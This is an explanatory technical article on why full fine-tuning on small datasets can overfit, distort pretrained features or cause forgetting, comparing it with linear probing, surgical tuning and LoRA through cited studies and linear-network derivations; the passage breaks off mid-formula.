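# Why full fine-tuning on small datasets can overfit and erase pretrained features, and when tuning fewer parameters avoids it

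## What fine-tuning changes, and three ways it can fail

Fine-tuning continues training a neural network on a new task, starting from the weights it learned on an earlier one. The earlier stage, called pretraining, usually uses far more data. The pretraining data come from the source distribution, and the data for the new task come from the target distribution. Fine-tuning is standard for both image classifiers and language models because a thousand labelled examples are often enough to adapt a large network, though seldom enough to train one from scratch.

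Full fine-tuning, the simplest kind, lets every weight change. When target data are scarce, the network may fit the new examples but perform worse than it needed to on more data of the same kind, on slightly different data, or on tasks it could do before. Freezing most of the weights sometimes prevents this, though it is less clear why than the usual explanation (fewer parameters, less overfitting) suggests.

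### What pretraining provides

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights or parameters, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Networks are trained by gradient descent. A loss measures how wrong the predictions are on the training examples, and each step slightly adjusts every trainable weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

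A network's last layer is called the head. The layers below it turn an input into features, a list of numbers that represents the input, and the head turns those features into a prediction. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) writes this as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $B$ is the weights of the lower layers, $g_B(x)$ is the features and $v$ is the head. A classifier with ten classes has ten such heads, one per class, and picks the class with the highest score.

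A pretrained network is worth reusing mostly because of its features. In networks trained on natural photographs, the first layer nearly always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task, while the last layer depends on the particular classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) studied where features change from general to task-specific. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. Then they copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped noticeably when they copied four or more layers, partly because the higher features suited the old classes and partly because copying separated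 neighbouring layers that had adapted to one another.

Yosinski and colleagues also described the usual advice at the time, which was to freeze the copied layers if the target dataset is small and those layers have many parameters, because tuning them may cause overfitting. The main concern behind this advice is the number of trainable parameters.

### Which weights move

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted an image classifier to photographs corrupted in ways such as frost, blur or pixelation. The network had learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, from the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its accuracy on severely corrupted images averaged 52.6% over 14 types of corruption. To adapt it to each type, they had 1,000 labelled images with that corruption.

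Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them. Linear probing trains only the head, so each image's features stay the same. First-layer tuning trains only the first layer and freezes the rest, including the head. The features still change, because the frozen layers receive different inputs. If the first layer can learn to undo the frost, the later layers can work as they did before. Lee and colleagues use the name surgical fine-tuning for training any small contiguous group of layers and freezing the rest.

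Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen et al., 2021), restricts training differently. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. (Here $B$ is one of the thin matrices, not the lower-layer weights.) If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network is initially identical to the pretrained one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training fewer parameters does not by itself keep changes in the network's behaviour small, because LoRA can alter many layers at once, and with them the features.

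### Overfitting, feature distortion and forgetting

A fine-tuned network overfits when it fits the target training examples but does worse than necessary on new target examples. Detecting this requires comparing its accuracy with that of a better alternative on held-out target data, here corrupted photographs that were not used in the tuning. Lee and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on the 1,000 images raised average accuracy from 52.6% to 79.9%, but tuning a single block of layers raised it to 82.8%. They chose learning rates and stopping points on held-out target images for both methods, so training too long does not by itself explain the gap. They suspect overfitting, which by this definition can occur even when fine-tuning greatly improves the network.

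Feature distortion occurs when fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs more than others, so that one head no longer works for both. During training, the head and the features change together until they fit the training examples. The features of inputs unlike those examples change less, and the updated head misclassifies them. Kumar and colleagues tested for this on Living-17, a set of animal photographs where the fine-tuning images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the shifted test images show brown bears and polar bears. They measured how far each image's features moved during full fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about an eighth, and average distance doesn't measure how much the mismatch reduced accuracy. Researchers therefore more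 often measure accuracy on shifted data, which is a less specific test because accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to distortion.

Forgetting is the loss of performance on something the pretrained model could do before fine-tuning. Researchers can measure it by comparing accuracy (or loss) on an old task before and after fine-tuning, but a drop doesn't always mean the model has lost features. CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can classify images for a task it has never trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A separate text encoder turns the class names into features, which serve as the head. If fine-tuning changes the image features but not the text encoder, the old head may stop working even though the image features still separate the classes. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*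 (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures forgetting by training a new linear probe on the old task before and after fine-tuning and taking the difference in accuracy. Because each probe is fitted to the features as they are at that point, a fall in probe accuracy points to lost features rather than a head that no longer fits them.

### Each failure without the others

A model can overfit even when its features do not change. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023) reports that, with very few labelled images, linear probes on CLIP-style models do significantly worse than the zero-shot classifiers they replace. The features are frozen, so performance on every other task is unchanged. The remedy was to initialize the probe from the zero-shot classifier and keep it from moving far from that starting point.

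Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when results on the target task are excellent. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tuned CLIP on 1,600 satellite images of land use. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on held-out satellite images, compared with 95.2% for LoRA and 85.1% for linear probing, so there was no sign of overfitting. But the model kept only 41.2% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects in 100 classes, falling from 61.3% to about 25%. Because Xia kept the text encoder frozen, some of the drop may have occurred because the tuned image features no longer matched the text-based classification head. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Mukhoti and colleagues tuned CLIP on a larger set of images from the same satellite collection and found that probe accuracy fell on nearly every other dataset they checked.

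A network can forget its original task even when its features don't change. In a test called CIFAR-Flip, Lee and colleagues kept the ordinary CIFAR-10 images but renumbered the classes, so that label $y$ became $9 - y$. Tuning only the last layer worked best, with 93.8% accuracy on the new labels. The network gets all of those images wrong under the old labels, so its accuracy on the original task is at most 6.2%. There is little overfitting and the features aren't distorted, so restoring the old last layer would recover the original accuracy.

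Living-17 also illustrates distortion. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on new photographs of the familiar kinds of animal, 97.1% to 96.5%, but lost on the unfamiliar kinds, 77.8% to 82.2%. The first result is evidence against overfitting in the sense defined above. The second does not show forgetting, because the pretrained network had no head for these 17 classes and so had no earlier accuracy to lose. Linear probing still came out ahead on average across their datasets when Kumar and colleagues stopped each run at the point where it did best on the shifted data.

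### Different tests under the same name

These distinctions matter because papers that seem to disagree often report results from different tests. A network tuned on 1,000 frosted photographs can be tested on other frosted photographs, on blurred ones, or on an unrelated task it could do before tuning. A good result on the first test implies little about the other two.

Lee and colleagues ask the first question. Their experiments, and their proof that tuning the first layer can beat full fine-tuning in a linear network, concern accuracy on the target distribution. Accuracy on frosted images does not measure whether the tuned network can still classify clean ones. Kumar and colleagues ask the second question, and find across ten datasets that full fine-tuning tends to be more accurate than linear probing on data like the fine-tuning set, but less accurate on data shifted away from it. They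 also start with a new, randomly initialised head on the pretrained layers, whereas the head in the corrupted-photograph case has already been trained on the source task.

This is harder to see because papers use "out-of-distribution" differently. Kumar and colleagues call data in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Lee and colleagues label some of their target test sets "OOD" because those sets differ from the source data.

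Language-model studies use "OOD" even more broadly. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tune models to follow instructions and report "OOD performance" on ten general benchmarks of reasoning, question answering and similar skills. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also use "OOD" for all tasks not directly related to instruction following, and they state that this departs from earlier work. A drop on such tasks is forgetting. It is only weak evidence about whether the model follows slightly unusual instructions badly, which would be the counterpart of the polar bears.

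Even studies that explicitly examine forgetting measure it in different ways. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tune models on code or mathematics and measure forgetting with common-sense and science questions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks accuracy on earlier tasks as a language model learns later ones. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use the loss on pretraining text in their smaller experiments. They conclude that full fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than LoRA when many learning rates are compared, whereas the other two papers mostly favour LoRA.

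### Why extra freedom should not hurt, and does

Full fine-tuning can represent every solution that partial tuning can. If changing only the first layer solves the corrupted-photograph task, full fine-tuning can make the same change and leave the other layers as they were. It can also match any head that linear probing finds and any LoRA update, since the product $BA$ can be added to the original matrix. The best network that full fine-tuning can reach is therefore at least as good as the best that any restricted method can reach. If full fine-tuning does worse, the cause must be which solution training reaches.

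A large network can reach the same training loss on a small dataset with many different settings of its weights. Which setting gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights and how it updates them, an effect known as implicit regularization. Rofin and colleagues show this in language models. Among networks tuned to the same training loss, those tuned with higher learning rates retained less of their general ability.

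The effect appears even in a network with three weights. The network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head $v$. Pretraining has set all three weights to 1, so the output is $x_1 + x_2$. The only fine-tuning example is the input $(1, 0)$, with correct answer 2.

- First-layer tuning raises $b_1$ to 2, and the network computes $2x_1 + x_2$.
- Linear probing raises $v$ to 2, which gives $2x_1 + 2x_2$.
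- Full fine-tuning, in very small steps, raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, because they start equal and receive equal gradients. Both stop at $\sqrt{2}$, and the network computes $2x_1 + \sqrt{2}\,x_2$.

All three methods fit the example exactly. The example carried no information about the input $(0, 1)$, where first-layer tuning outputs 1, linear probing outputs 2 and full fine-tuning outputs roughly 1.41. If pretraining had the second input right and only the first needed correcting, the correct output is 1. If the pretrained feature was right and only its scale was off, the correct output is 2. Full fine-tuning could have represented either function, but gradient descent reached neither. Full fine-tuning would have been the most accurate method if the correct output were near 1.41. In this small case, freezing weights helps when pretraining had already got the frozen part right.

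## Overfitting with few examples: what a one-layer model shows

In the three-weight network above, gradient descent changed the head and the feature together. Removing the head leaves linear regression, which predicts $w \cdot x$, the sum of each input number times its weight. Linear regression is a useful baseline because exact formulas for its errors show how much error too few examples can cause even when there can be no mismatch between layers.

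### Where gradient descent ends up

Let $w_0$ be the pretrained weights and $w_\star$ the weights that give correct answers on the target task. The $n$ fine-tuning inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, and their answers are $y = Xw_\star$, with no noise for now. There are fewer examples than weights. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta X^\top (y - Xw),$$

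where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The vector $y - Xw$ lists the current errors, and multiplying it by $X^\top$ adds up the training inputs, each weighted by its error. Every step is therefore a combination of training inputs. The set of all such combinations is the training span, and no step ever moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to it.

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, start from a known result about where this process ends. If training continues until the model fits every example exactly, the final weights are

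$$\hat w = P_\parallel w_\star + P_\perp w_0,$$

where $P_\parallel$ keeps the part of a vector inside the training span and $P_\perp$ keeps the part perpendicular to it. Shachaf and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Inside the span the examples leave only one possible value, and outside it the weights never moved. The result is also the fitting solution nearest to $w_0$, because any other one adds some movement outside the span, which increases the distance and does nothing for the fit.

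Suppose the pretrained weights are $(1, 1, 0)$ and the correct ones are $(1, 1, 2)$. There are two training examples: the input $(1, 0, 0)$ with answer 1, and the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with answer 2. The model already gets the first one right, so only the second changes the weights, raising the third from 0 to 2. Fine-tuning therefore ends at the correct weights, even though no example covered the second axis. The second weight was trainable, but its gradient was always zero. A million more weights like it would also have kept their values, so having many trainable parameters does not by itself erase anything.

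Nor does it teach the model anything about directions it hasn't seen. If the correct second weight had been 3, fine-tuning would have left it at 1. In general the error on new target inputs is

$$\left\| \Sigma^{1/2} P_\perp (w_\star - w_0) \right\|^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. All of the error comes from disagreement between $w_0$ and $w_\star$ that the examples did not reach, and it counts for more in directions where new inputs vary a lot.

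Shachaf and colleagues checked this with 1,000 weights and inputs that varied five times as much in 50 of the directions as in the other 950. They held the distance between $w_0$ and $w_\star$ fixed and changed only the directions in which the two differed. With very few examples, the error was lower when the difference was in the 950 low-variance directions. With more examples, the error was lower when the difference was in the 50 high-variance directions, and training removed that difference with well under 1,000 examples.

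The result protects the weights, but predictions can still get worse. Suppose pretraining set one weight too high by 1 and another too low by 1, and the two inputs are nearly always equal. The errors cancel, so predictions are good. Fine-tuning on a single odd example that contains only the first input corrects the first weight but leaves the second unchanged, which makes predictions on ordinary inputs wrong. This failure requires correlated inputs and an unlucky example. A two-layer network is easier to damage because fine-tuning also changes the head, which every direction shares.

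### The cost of noise

Real labels contain mistakes, so suppose each label is $w_\star \cdot x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that there are more examples than weights. The training inputs then normally span every direction, so gradient descent run to convergence reaches the ordinary least-squares solution from any starting point. The pretrained weights $w_0$ affect the result only if some of them stay frozen or training stops early.

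With $p$ free weights, $n$ examples and Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the noise adds an expected error of

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{p}{n - p - 1}$$

on new inputs, provided $p < n - 1$. To derive this, write the noise in the training answers as a vector $\varepsilon$. Least squares turns it into an error in the weights of $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon$, which has covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$ for given inputs. The average squared error on a new input is then $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma (X^\top X)^{-1}\right)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For Gaussian inputs, $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ averages to $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. That leaves the trace of a $p \times p$ identity matrix, which is $p$, over $n-p-1$.

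With 50 examples, fitting 5 free weights adds about $0.11\,\sigma^2$ of error, and fitting 40 adds about $4.4\,\sigma^2$, roughly 39 times as much for eight times as many weights.

Freezing 35 of those 40 weights at their pretrained values avoids most of this, but any mistakes in the frozen weights stay. Let $b$ be the sum of their squared mistakes, and take independent inputs with variance 1. The mistakes add $b$ to the error directly and also act as extra noise when fitting the other five weights, so the total is $b + (\sigma^2 + b)\cdot\frac{5}{44}$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is less than 4.4 when $b$ is below about 3.9. With 500 examples instead of 50, the break-even value of $b$ falls to about 0.08.

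So freezing helps when the error it adds by restricting the model is smaller than the variance it removes (the part of the error that would change with another noisy sample). With more data, freezing removes less variance, but $b$ does not change. Better pretraining reduces $b$. In this model, the old advice to freeze layers when the dataset is small is right only if the frozen weights are good enough.

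### More weights than examples

The formula breaks down as $p$ approaches $n$, and fine-tuned networks are far beyond that point, with perhaps a thousand examples and tens of millions of weights. In that range many settings of the weights fit the noisy answers exactly, and gradient descent again picks the one nearest to $w_0$. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the error from noise becomes

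$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{n}{p - n - 1}$$

for $p > n + 1$. It now falls as weights are added. With 50 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Free weights | Expected error from noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

With 60 weights, the model can only just fit the noise, and doing so takes large changes to its weights. With 1,000, a small change to each weight is enough, and these changes barely affect the output for a new input because it is usually almost perpendicular to the 50 training inputs. Noise therefore affects predictions on new inputs less in a model with 1,000 free weights than in one with 5.

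Fine-tuning also learns less in this setting, removing only a fraction $n/p$ of the squared distance between $w_0$ and $w_\star$, here 5%. Fitting the noisy examples exactly improves the pretrained model only if that squared distance started above $\sigma^2 p/(p-n-1)$, or about $1.05\,\sigma^2$ for 1,000 weights, and makes the model worse if it started below.

Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts well. Whether this happens depends on the covariance of the inputs, and the numbers in the table assume the most convenient case. If the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, noise in those directions behaves more as it would in a small model. Either way, $p$ is a poor measure of capacity once it exceeds $n$, because it only counts the directions in which the weights could move, while the error depends on how far they move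 and in which directions.

### A bound based on distance

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, proved a guarantee for deep networks that uses distance in place of a parameter count. They measure the size of a weight matrix by adding up the absolute values in each row and taking the largest total. Layer $j$ has pretrained weights $W_j^0$ and fine-tuned weights $W_j$. Both have size at most $B_j$, and their difference has size at most $D_j$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network within these limits satisfies

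$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} \;+\; \frac{4\sqrt{\log(2d)}\; c\,\rho\, C \left(\sum_{j} \frac{D_j}{B_j}\right) \prod_{j} 2B_j}{\sqrt{m}} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $c$ the number of classes, $d$ the number of input values and $C$ the largest absolute value any of them takes. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change at most $\rho$ times as fast as the network's output. The activation function in each layer must not magnify differences between its inputs. The fine-tuning examples must be independent draws from the target distribution, and the pretrained weights must not depend on them. The limits $B_j$ and $D_j$ must be chosen in advance.

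The number of weights appears only indirectly, because wider layers have longer rows to sum. Halving every $D_j$ halves the middle term, as quadrupling the data would. Better pretraining should also help, because fine-tuning then needs to move the weights less.

The bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. With eight layers, $B_j = 1$, ten classes, 1,000 small colour photographs of 3,072 values each, and $\rho = C = 1$, the middle term is about 956 times the total distance moved. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the distances add up to about 0.001 or less. Gouk and colleagues evaluated their bounds on a small network for handwritten digits and also found them too loose to guarantee test performance.

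The idea behind the bound held up better in their experiments. They fine-tuned every layer without freezing any weights, but after each step they pulled back weights that had strayed beyond a set radius. On seven image datasets, this raised the accuracy of a 101-layer network by 4 to 20 points over ordinary fine-tuning. On photographs of cats and dogs, too small a radius made the network underfit, and too large a radius made it overfit slightly.

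Distance is still an incomplete measure, since two cases in the 1,000-weight experiment had the same distance but very different errors. Shachaf and colleagues also fine-tuned between pairs of digit-recognition tasks with 10 examples. Squared distance accounted for 69% of the variation in accuracy, while a bound that also used the covariance of the inputs accounted for 86%. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) adds curvature (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change). The resulting measure tracks the observed gap between training and test error across seven fine-tuning methods.

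### Probing and fine-tuning as examples increase

If freezing trades a fixed error for lower variance, linear probing should do better than full fine-tuning with very few examples and lose that advantage as the number of examples grows. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found roughly this pattern in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. They adapted 16 networks to 12 image datasets, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each, and full fine-tuning beat linear probing in 179 of 192 combinations. They then repeated the comparison with one of the networks on smaller subsets of the datasets. Linear probing did as well as fine-tuning or better with 47 to 800 examples in total, and fine-tuning did better with more.

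Later comparisons mostly fit this, though the crossover point is less clear. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) reports full fine-tuning 3 to 8 points behind linear probing with 200 images from a 100-class dataset, or two per class. At five per class, *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) reports nearly equal averages for CLIP over 20 datasets, with 66.3% for probing and 65.5% for fine-tuning. Probing did better on 14 of the 20, but fine-tuning led by 12 and 18 points on two of the others. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) reports fine-tuning 2 to 6 points ahead for all six networks tested on a texture dataset, with at most 80 images per class and the learning rate tuned for both methods.

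The parameter count does not explain the pattern well, because both methods have far more parameters than training examples ($p \gg n$). In the five-example comparison, CLIP represents each image with 512 numbers, so the head needs 513 weights per class, including the bias, and linear probing trains about a hundred weights for every training image. Linear probing differs in that it keeps the pretrained features fixed.

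*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the pattern. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger tuned all of CLIP on 11 datasets with 1 to 16 examples per class. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient computed on a small batch of examples. Average accuracy rose from 64.1% without tuning to 72.8% with one example per class and 83.0% with 16. At every sample size, this beat LP++, a strengthened form of linear probing, as well as LoRA and several other methods that train few parameters. They ran each method with one fixed configuration, so some of the other methods might do better with different settings. CLIP also starts with its zero-shot classifier, whereas Kornblith and colleagues had to train a new head from scratch.

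When Mrabah and colleagues switched to Adam, which most fine-tuning uses in some form, accuracy fell to 10.3% with one example per class and 31.1% with 16. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so even weights with tiny gradients move substantially. At the same nominal learning rate, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's on the three datasets where they measured it. Lowering Adam's learning rate until the first steps matched raised its average accuracy over six datasets and all five sample sizes from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%, with every weight still being trained.

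## How full fine-tuning distorts features in a two-layer linear network

In the one-layer model, fine-tuning never changes the weights in directions that the examples do not cover. In a two-layer network, it still leaves the features of inputs in those directions unchanged, but it changes the head, which all inputs share. Kumar and colleagues proved that this alone can make full fine-tuning less accurate than linear probing, even with noiseless labels and no matter how long training runs.

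### The model and its gradients

The network predicts $v \cdot Bx$. The $k \times d$ matrix $B$ turns $d$ input values into $k$ features, and the head $v$ has one weight per feature. The correct answer for every input, familiar or not, is $v_\star \cdot B_\star x$, so one set of ideal features and one ideal head would fit all the data. Pretraining supplies the starting matrix $B_0$, while the new head $v_0$ starts at zero or at random values. Keeping a pretrained head changes the analysis, as the proof about first-layer tuning will show.

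The network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so it can only compute linear functions of its input, with overall weights $w = B^\top v$. A single layer could represent the same functions, but two layers train differently because gradient descent adjusts $v$ and $B$ separately and each one's gradient depends on the other.

The loss is the squared error $\|XB^\top v - y\|^2$, where $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ their answers, as before. Kumar and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Write $g = X^\top(XB^\top v - y)$ for the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its current error. Then full fine-tuning follows

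$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2Bg, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -2\,v\,g^\top.$$

Linear probing follows only the left-hand equation, with $B$ held at $B_0$.

Take an input $x$ perpendicular to the training span. The vector $g$ is a combination of training inputs, so $g^\top x = 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{d(Bx)}{dt} = -2\,v\,(g^\top x) = 0.$$

The features of $x$ never change during fine-tuning. The prediction for $x$ does change, because $v$ does.

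The head and the features also cannot move independently. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d(vv^\top)}{dt} = -2\left(Bgv^\top + vg^\top B^\top\right), \qquad \frac{d(BB^\top)}{dt} = -2\left(vg^\top B^\top + Bgv^\top\right).$$

The right-hand sides are equal, so $vv^\top - BB^\top$, called the balance invariant, keeps its starting value throughout training. Summing its diagonal entries shows that the sum of the squared head weights minus the sum of the squared feature weights is also constant. If the head grows, the features must grow too, and because they don't change outside the training span, they grow only inside it.

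Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the invariant for any two adjacent layers with no nonlinear function between them. A weaker form holds in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each neuron, the squared size of the incoming weights minus the squared size of the outgoing weights stays constant. The head and features are therefore linked in ReLU networks too.

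### A case with two inputs

Let the true weights be $(1, 1)$, so that the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The network has one feature, and its pretrained direction, $B_0 = (0.707, 0.707)$, is already right. The head starts at zero and only needs to reach 1.414 for the network to match the true weights. The only fine-tuning example is the input $(1, 0)$ with answer 1.

Linear probing increases the head weight $v$ until $0.707\,v = 1$, which gives $v = 1.414$. On the unseen input $(0, 1)$, the model then predicts $1.414 \times 0.707 = 1$, which is correct.

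Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the first feature weight $b_1$ together. The second feature weight stays at 0.707, since no example touches axis 2. The invariant $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_2^2$ starts at $-1$ and stays there, so $v^2 = b_1^2 - 0.5$. Training stops when the network fits its example, $v\,b_1 = 1$. Putting these together gives

$$b_1^4 - 0.5\,b_1^2 - 1 = 0,$$

so $b_1 = 1.132$ and $v = 0.884$. On $(0, 1)$ the network predicts $0.884 \times 0.707 = 0.625$, an error of 0.375.

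The pretrained feature responded equally to both inputs. After fine-tuning, it responds 1.6 times as strongly to the first as to the second, and the head's value fits only the stronger response. This is the simplest form of feature distortion, and it occurs without noise and with perfect accuracy on the training distribution.

Stopping fine-tuning at a different point could not make both predictions correct. The feature on axis 2 stays at 0.707, so the head would have to reach 1.414 for the prediction there to be correct. By the invariant, $b_1$ would then be 1.581, and the prediction on axis 1 would be 2.24 instead of 1.

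### A lower bound on the error

Kumar and colleagues extended this to any number of inputs and features. Let $S$ be the training span, $m$ its dimension, and $S^\perp$ the set of directions perpendicular to it. They assume that $m$ is less than $d - k$, so there are more than $k$ directions that the examples do not cover. Theorem 3.3 (numbered 3.2 in the Kumar and colleagues conference version) then bounds the error of full fine-tuning on shifted data from below, at every time during training:

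$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min\!\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|\right)}{(1 + \|w_\star\|)^2} \;-\; \epsilon\right).$$

- $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the average squared error on the shifted distribution.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over shifted inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how large those inputs are in the direction where they are smallest. It is positive only if the shifted data reach every direction, including those outside the training span.
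- $R_0$ is the set of directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between it and $S^\perp$. The cosine is positive when every direction in $R_0$ has some part that the examples do not cover.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the initial head is aligned with the ideal one.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. It bounds the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best possible rotation, since rotating the features and the head together changes no prediction. Both matrices have perpendicular rows of length 1.
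- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the vector of true weights.

In the two-input case the cosine is 0.707, $\varphi$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0. Taken at face value the formula gives 0.24 when the shifted inputs vary equally along both axes, compared with an actual error of 0.375. Kumar and colleagues drop constant factors near the end of the proof, however, so the bound holds only up to some fixed multiple. It is useful for showing what the error depends on, and much less so for predicting its size. (The two-input case has too few dimensions for the theorem's conditions. Adding two more inputs with zero true and pretrained weights, one of them covered by the data, satisfies the conditions and changes none of the final numbers.)

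The proof assumes that fine-tuning has reached a small error at some moment, and works backwards to the initial head.

1. Some input outside the training span produces every possible combination of feature values, up to scale. This is what the condition on the angle guarantees. The features of those inputs have not changed since pretraining and are close to the ideal ones. If the predictions there are nearly right, the current head $v$ must be close to $v_\star$.
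2. The overall weights $B^\top v$ are close to the true ones, by assumption. Since $v$ is close to $v_\star$, the vector $B^\top v_\star$ must also be close to $w_\star$, and so must $B_0^\top v_\star$, because the pretrained features were good. The squared lengths of $B^\top v_\star$ and $B_0^\top v_\star$ are therefore nearly equal. (The invariant is needed here as well, to keep $B$ from growing so large that small differences in the head matter.)
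3. Multiplying the invariant by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

$$(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v \cdot v_\star)^2 - \|B^\top v_\star\|^2.$$

The two squared lengths nearly cancel, which leaves $(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 \approx (v \cdot v_\star)^2 \approx (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2$, so $\varphi$ was small from the start. Equivalently, if the initial head was badly aligned, the network never reaches a small error on the shifted data.

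Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest one in the theorem. The theorem would then guarantee that fine-tuning causes errors in every direction outside the training span, rather than only some of them.

### Early stopping and smaller steps

Stopping early might help with ordinary overfitting, but it makes the predictions worse in the two-input case. The prediction on axis 2 climbs steadily from 0 to 0.625 during training. When the network is halfway to fitting its example, it predicts 0.5 on axis 1 and 0.39 on axis 2, so stopping there leaves both predictions further from 1 than training to the end would. In the general model, the lower bound holds throughout training, so no stopping rule can avoid it, even one that monitors the shifted data.

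Smaller steps don't help either, because gradient flow is already their limit. With a finite learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the invariant by

$$4\eta^2\left(Bgg^\top B^\top - \|g\|^2\, vv^\top\right),$$

which shrinks with the square of $\eta$. Du and colleagues proved, for the related problem of factoring a matrix into two smaller ones, that the imbalance between the factors stays small if the steps shrink fast enough over time.

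Large steps can break the link. In the two-input case, a single step with $\eta = 1$ raises the head from 0 to 1.414 but leaves the feature unchanged, because the feature's gradient is proportional to the head, which was still zero. The example then fits exactly, and training stops at the linear probing solution. This result depends on the particular numbers and isn't a general method, but it is a good reason to doubt that small steps protect features simply by being small.

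### Comparison with linear probing

A lower bound for fine-tuning doesn't by itself make probing better. Theorem 3.5 supplies the other half. It assumes that the fine-tuning inputs fill an $m$-dimensional subspace, with $k < m < d - k$ and at least $m$ examples, and that the ideal features are neither perpendicular to that subspace nor confined to it. Then, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones,

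$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{linear probing})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{full fine-tuning at time } t)} \;\to\; 0,$$

in probability, for all times $t$ at once. The error of probing is at most proportional to the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$, so it vanishes as the features improve. The error of fine-tuning stays above a positive constant, because the badly aligned head is still there.

How good the features must be before probing wins is a separate matter. For Gaussian inputs, Kumar and colleagues derive a sufficient condition,

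$$d(B_0, B_\star) \;<\; O\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_\star, S^\perp)\,\cos^2\theta_{\max}(R_\star, S)\,\delta^2}{\sqrt{k}\,\log(n/\delta)}\right),$$

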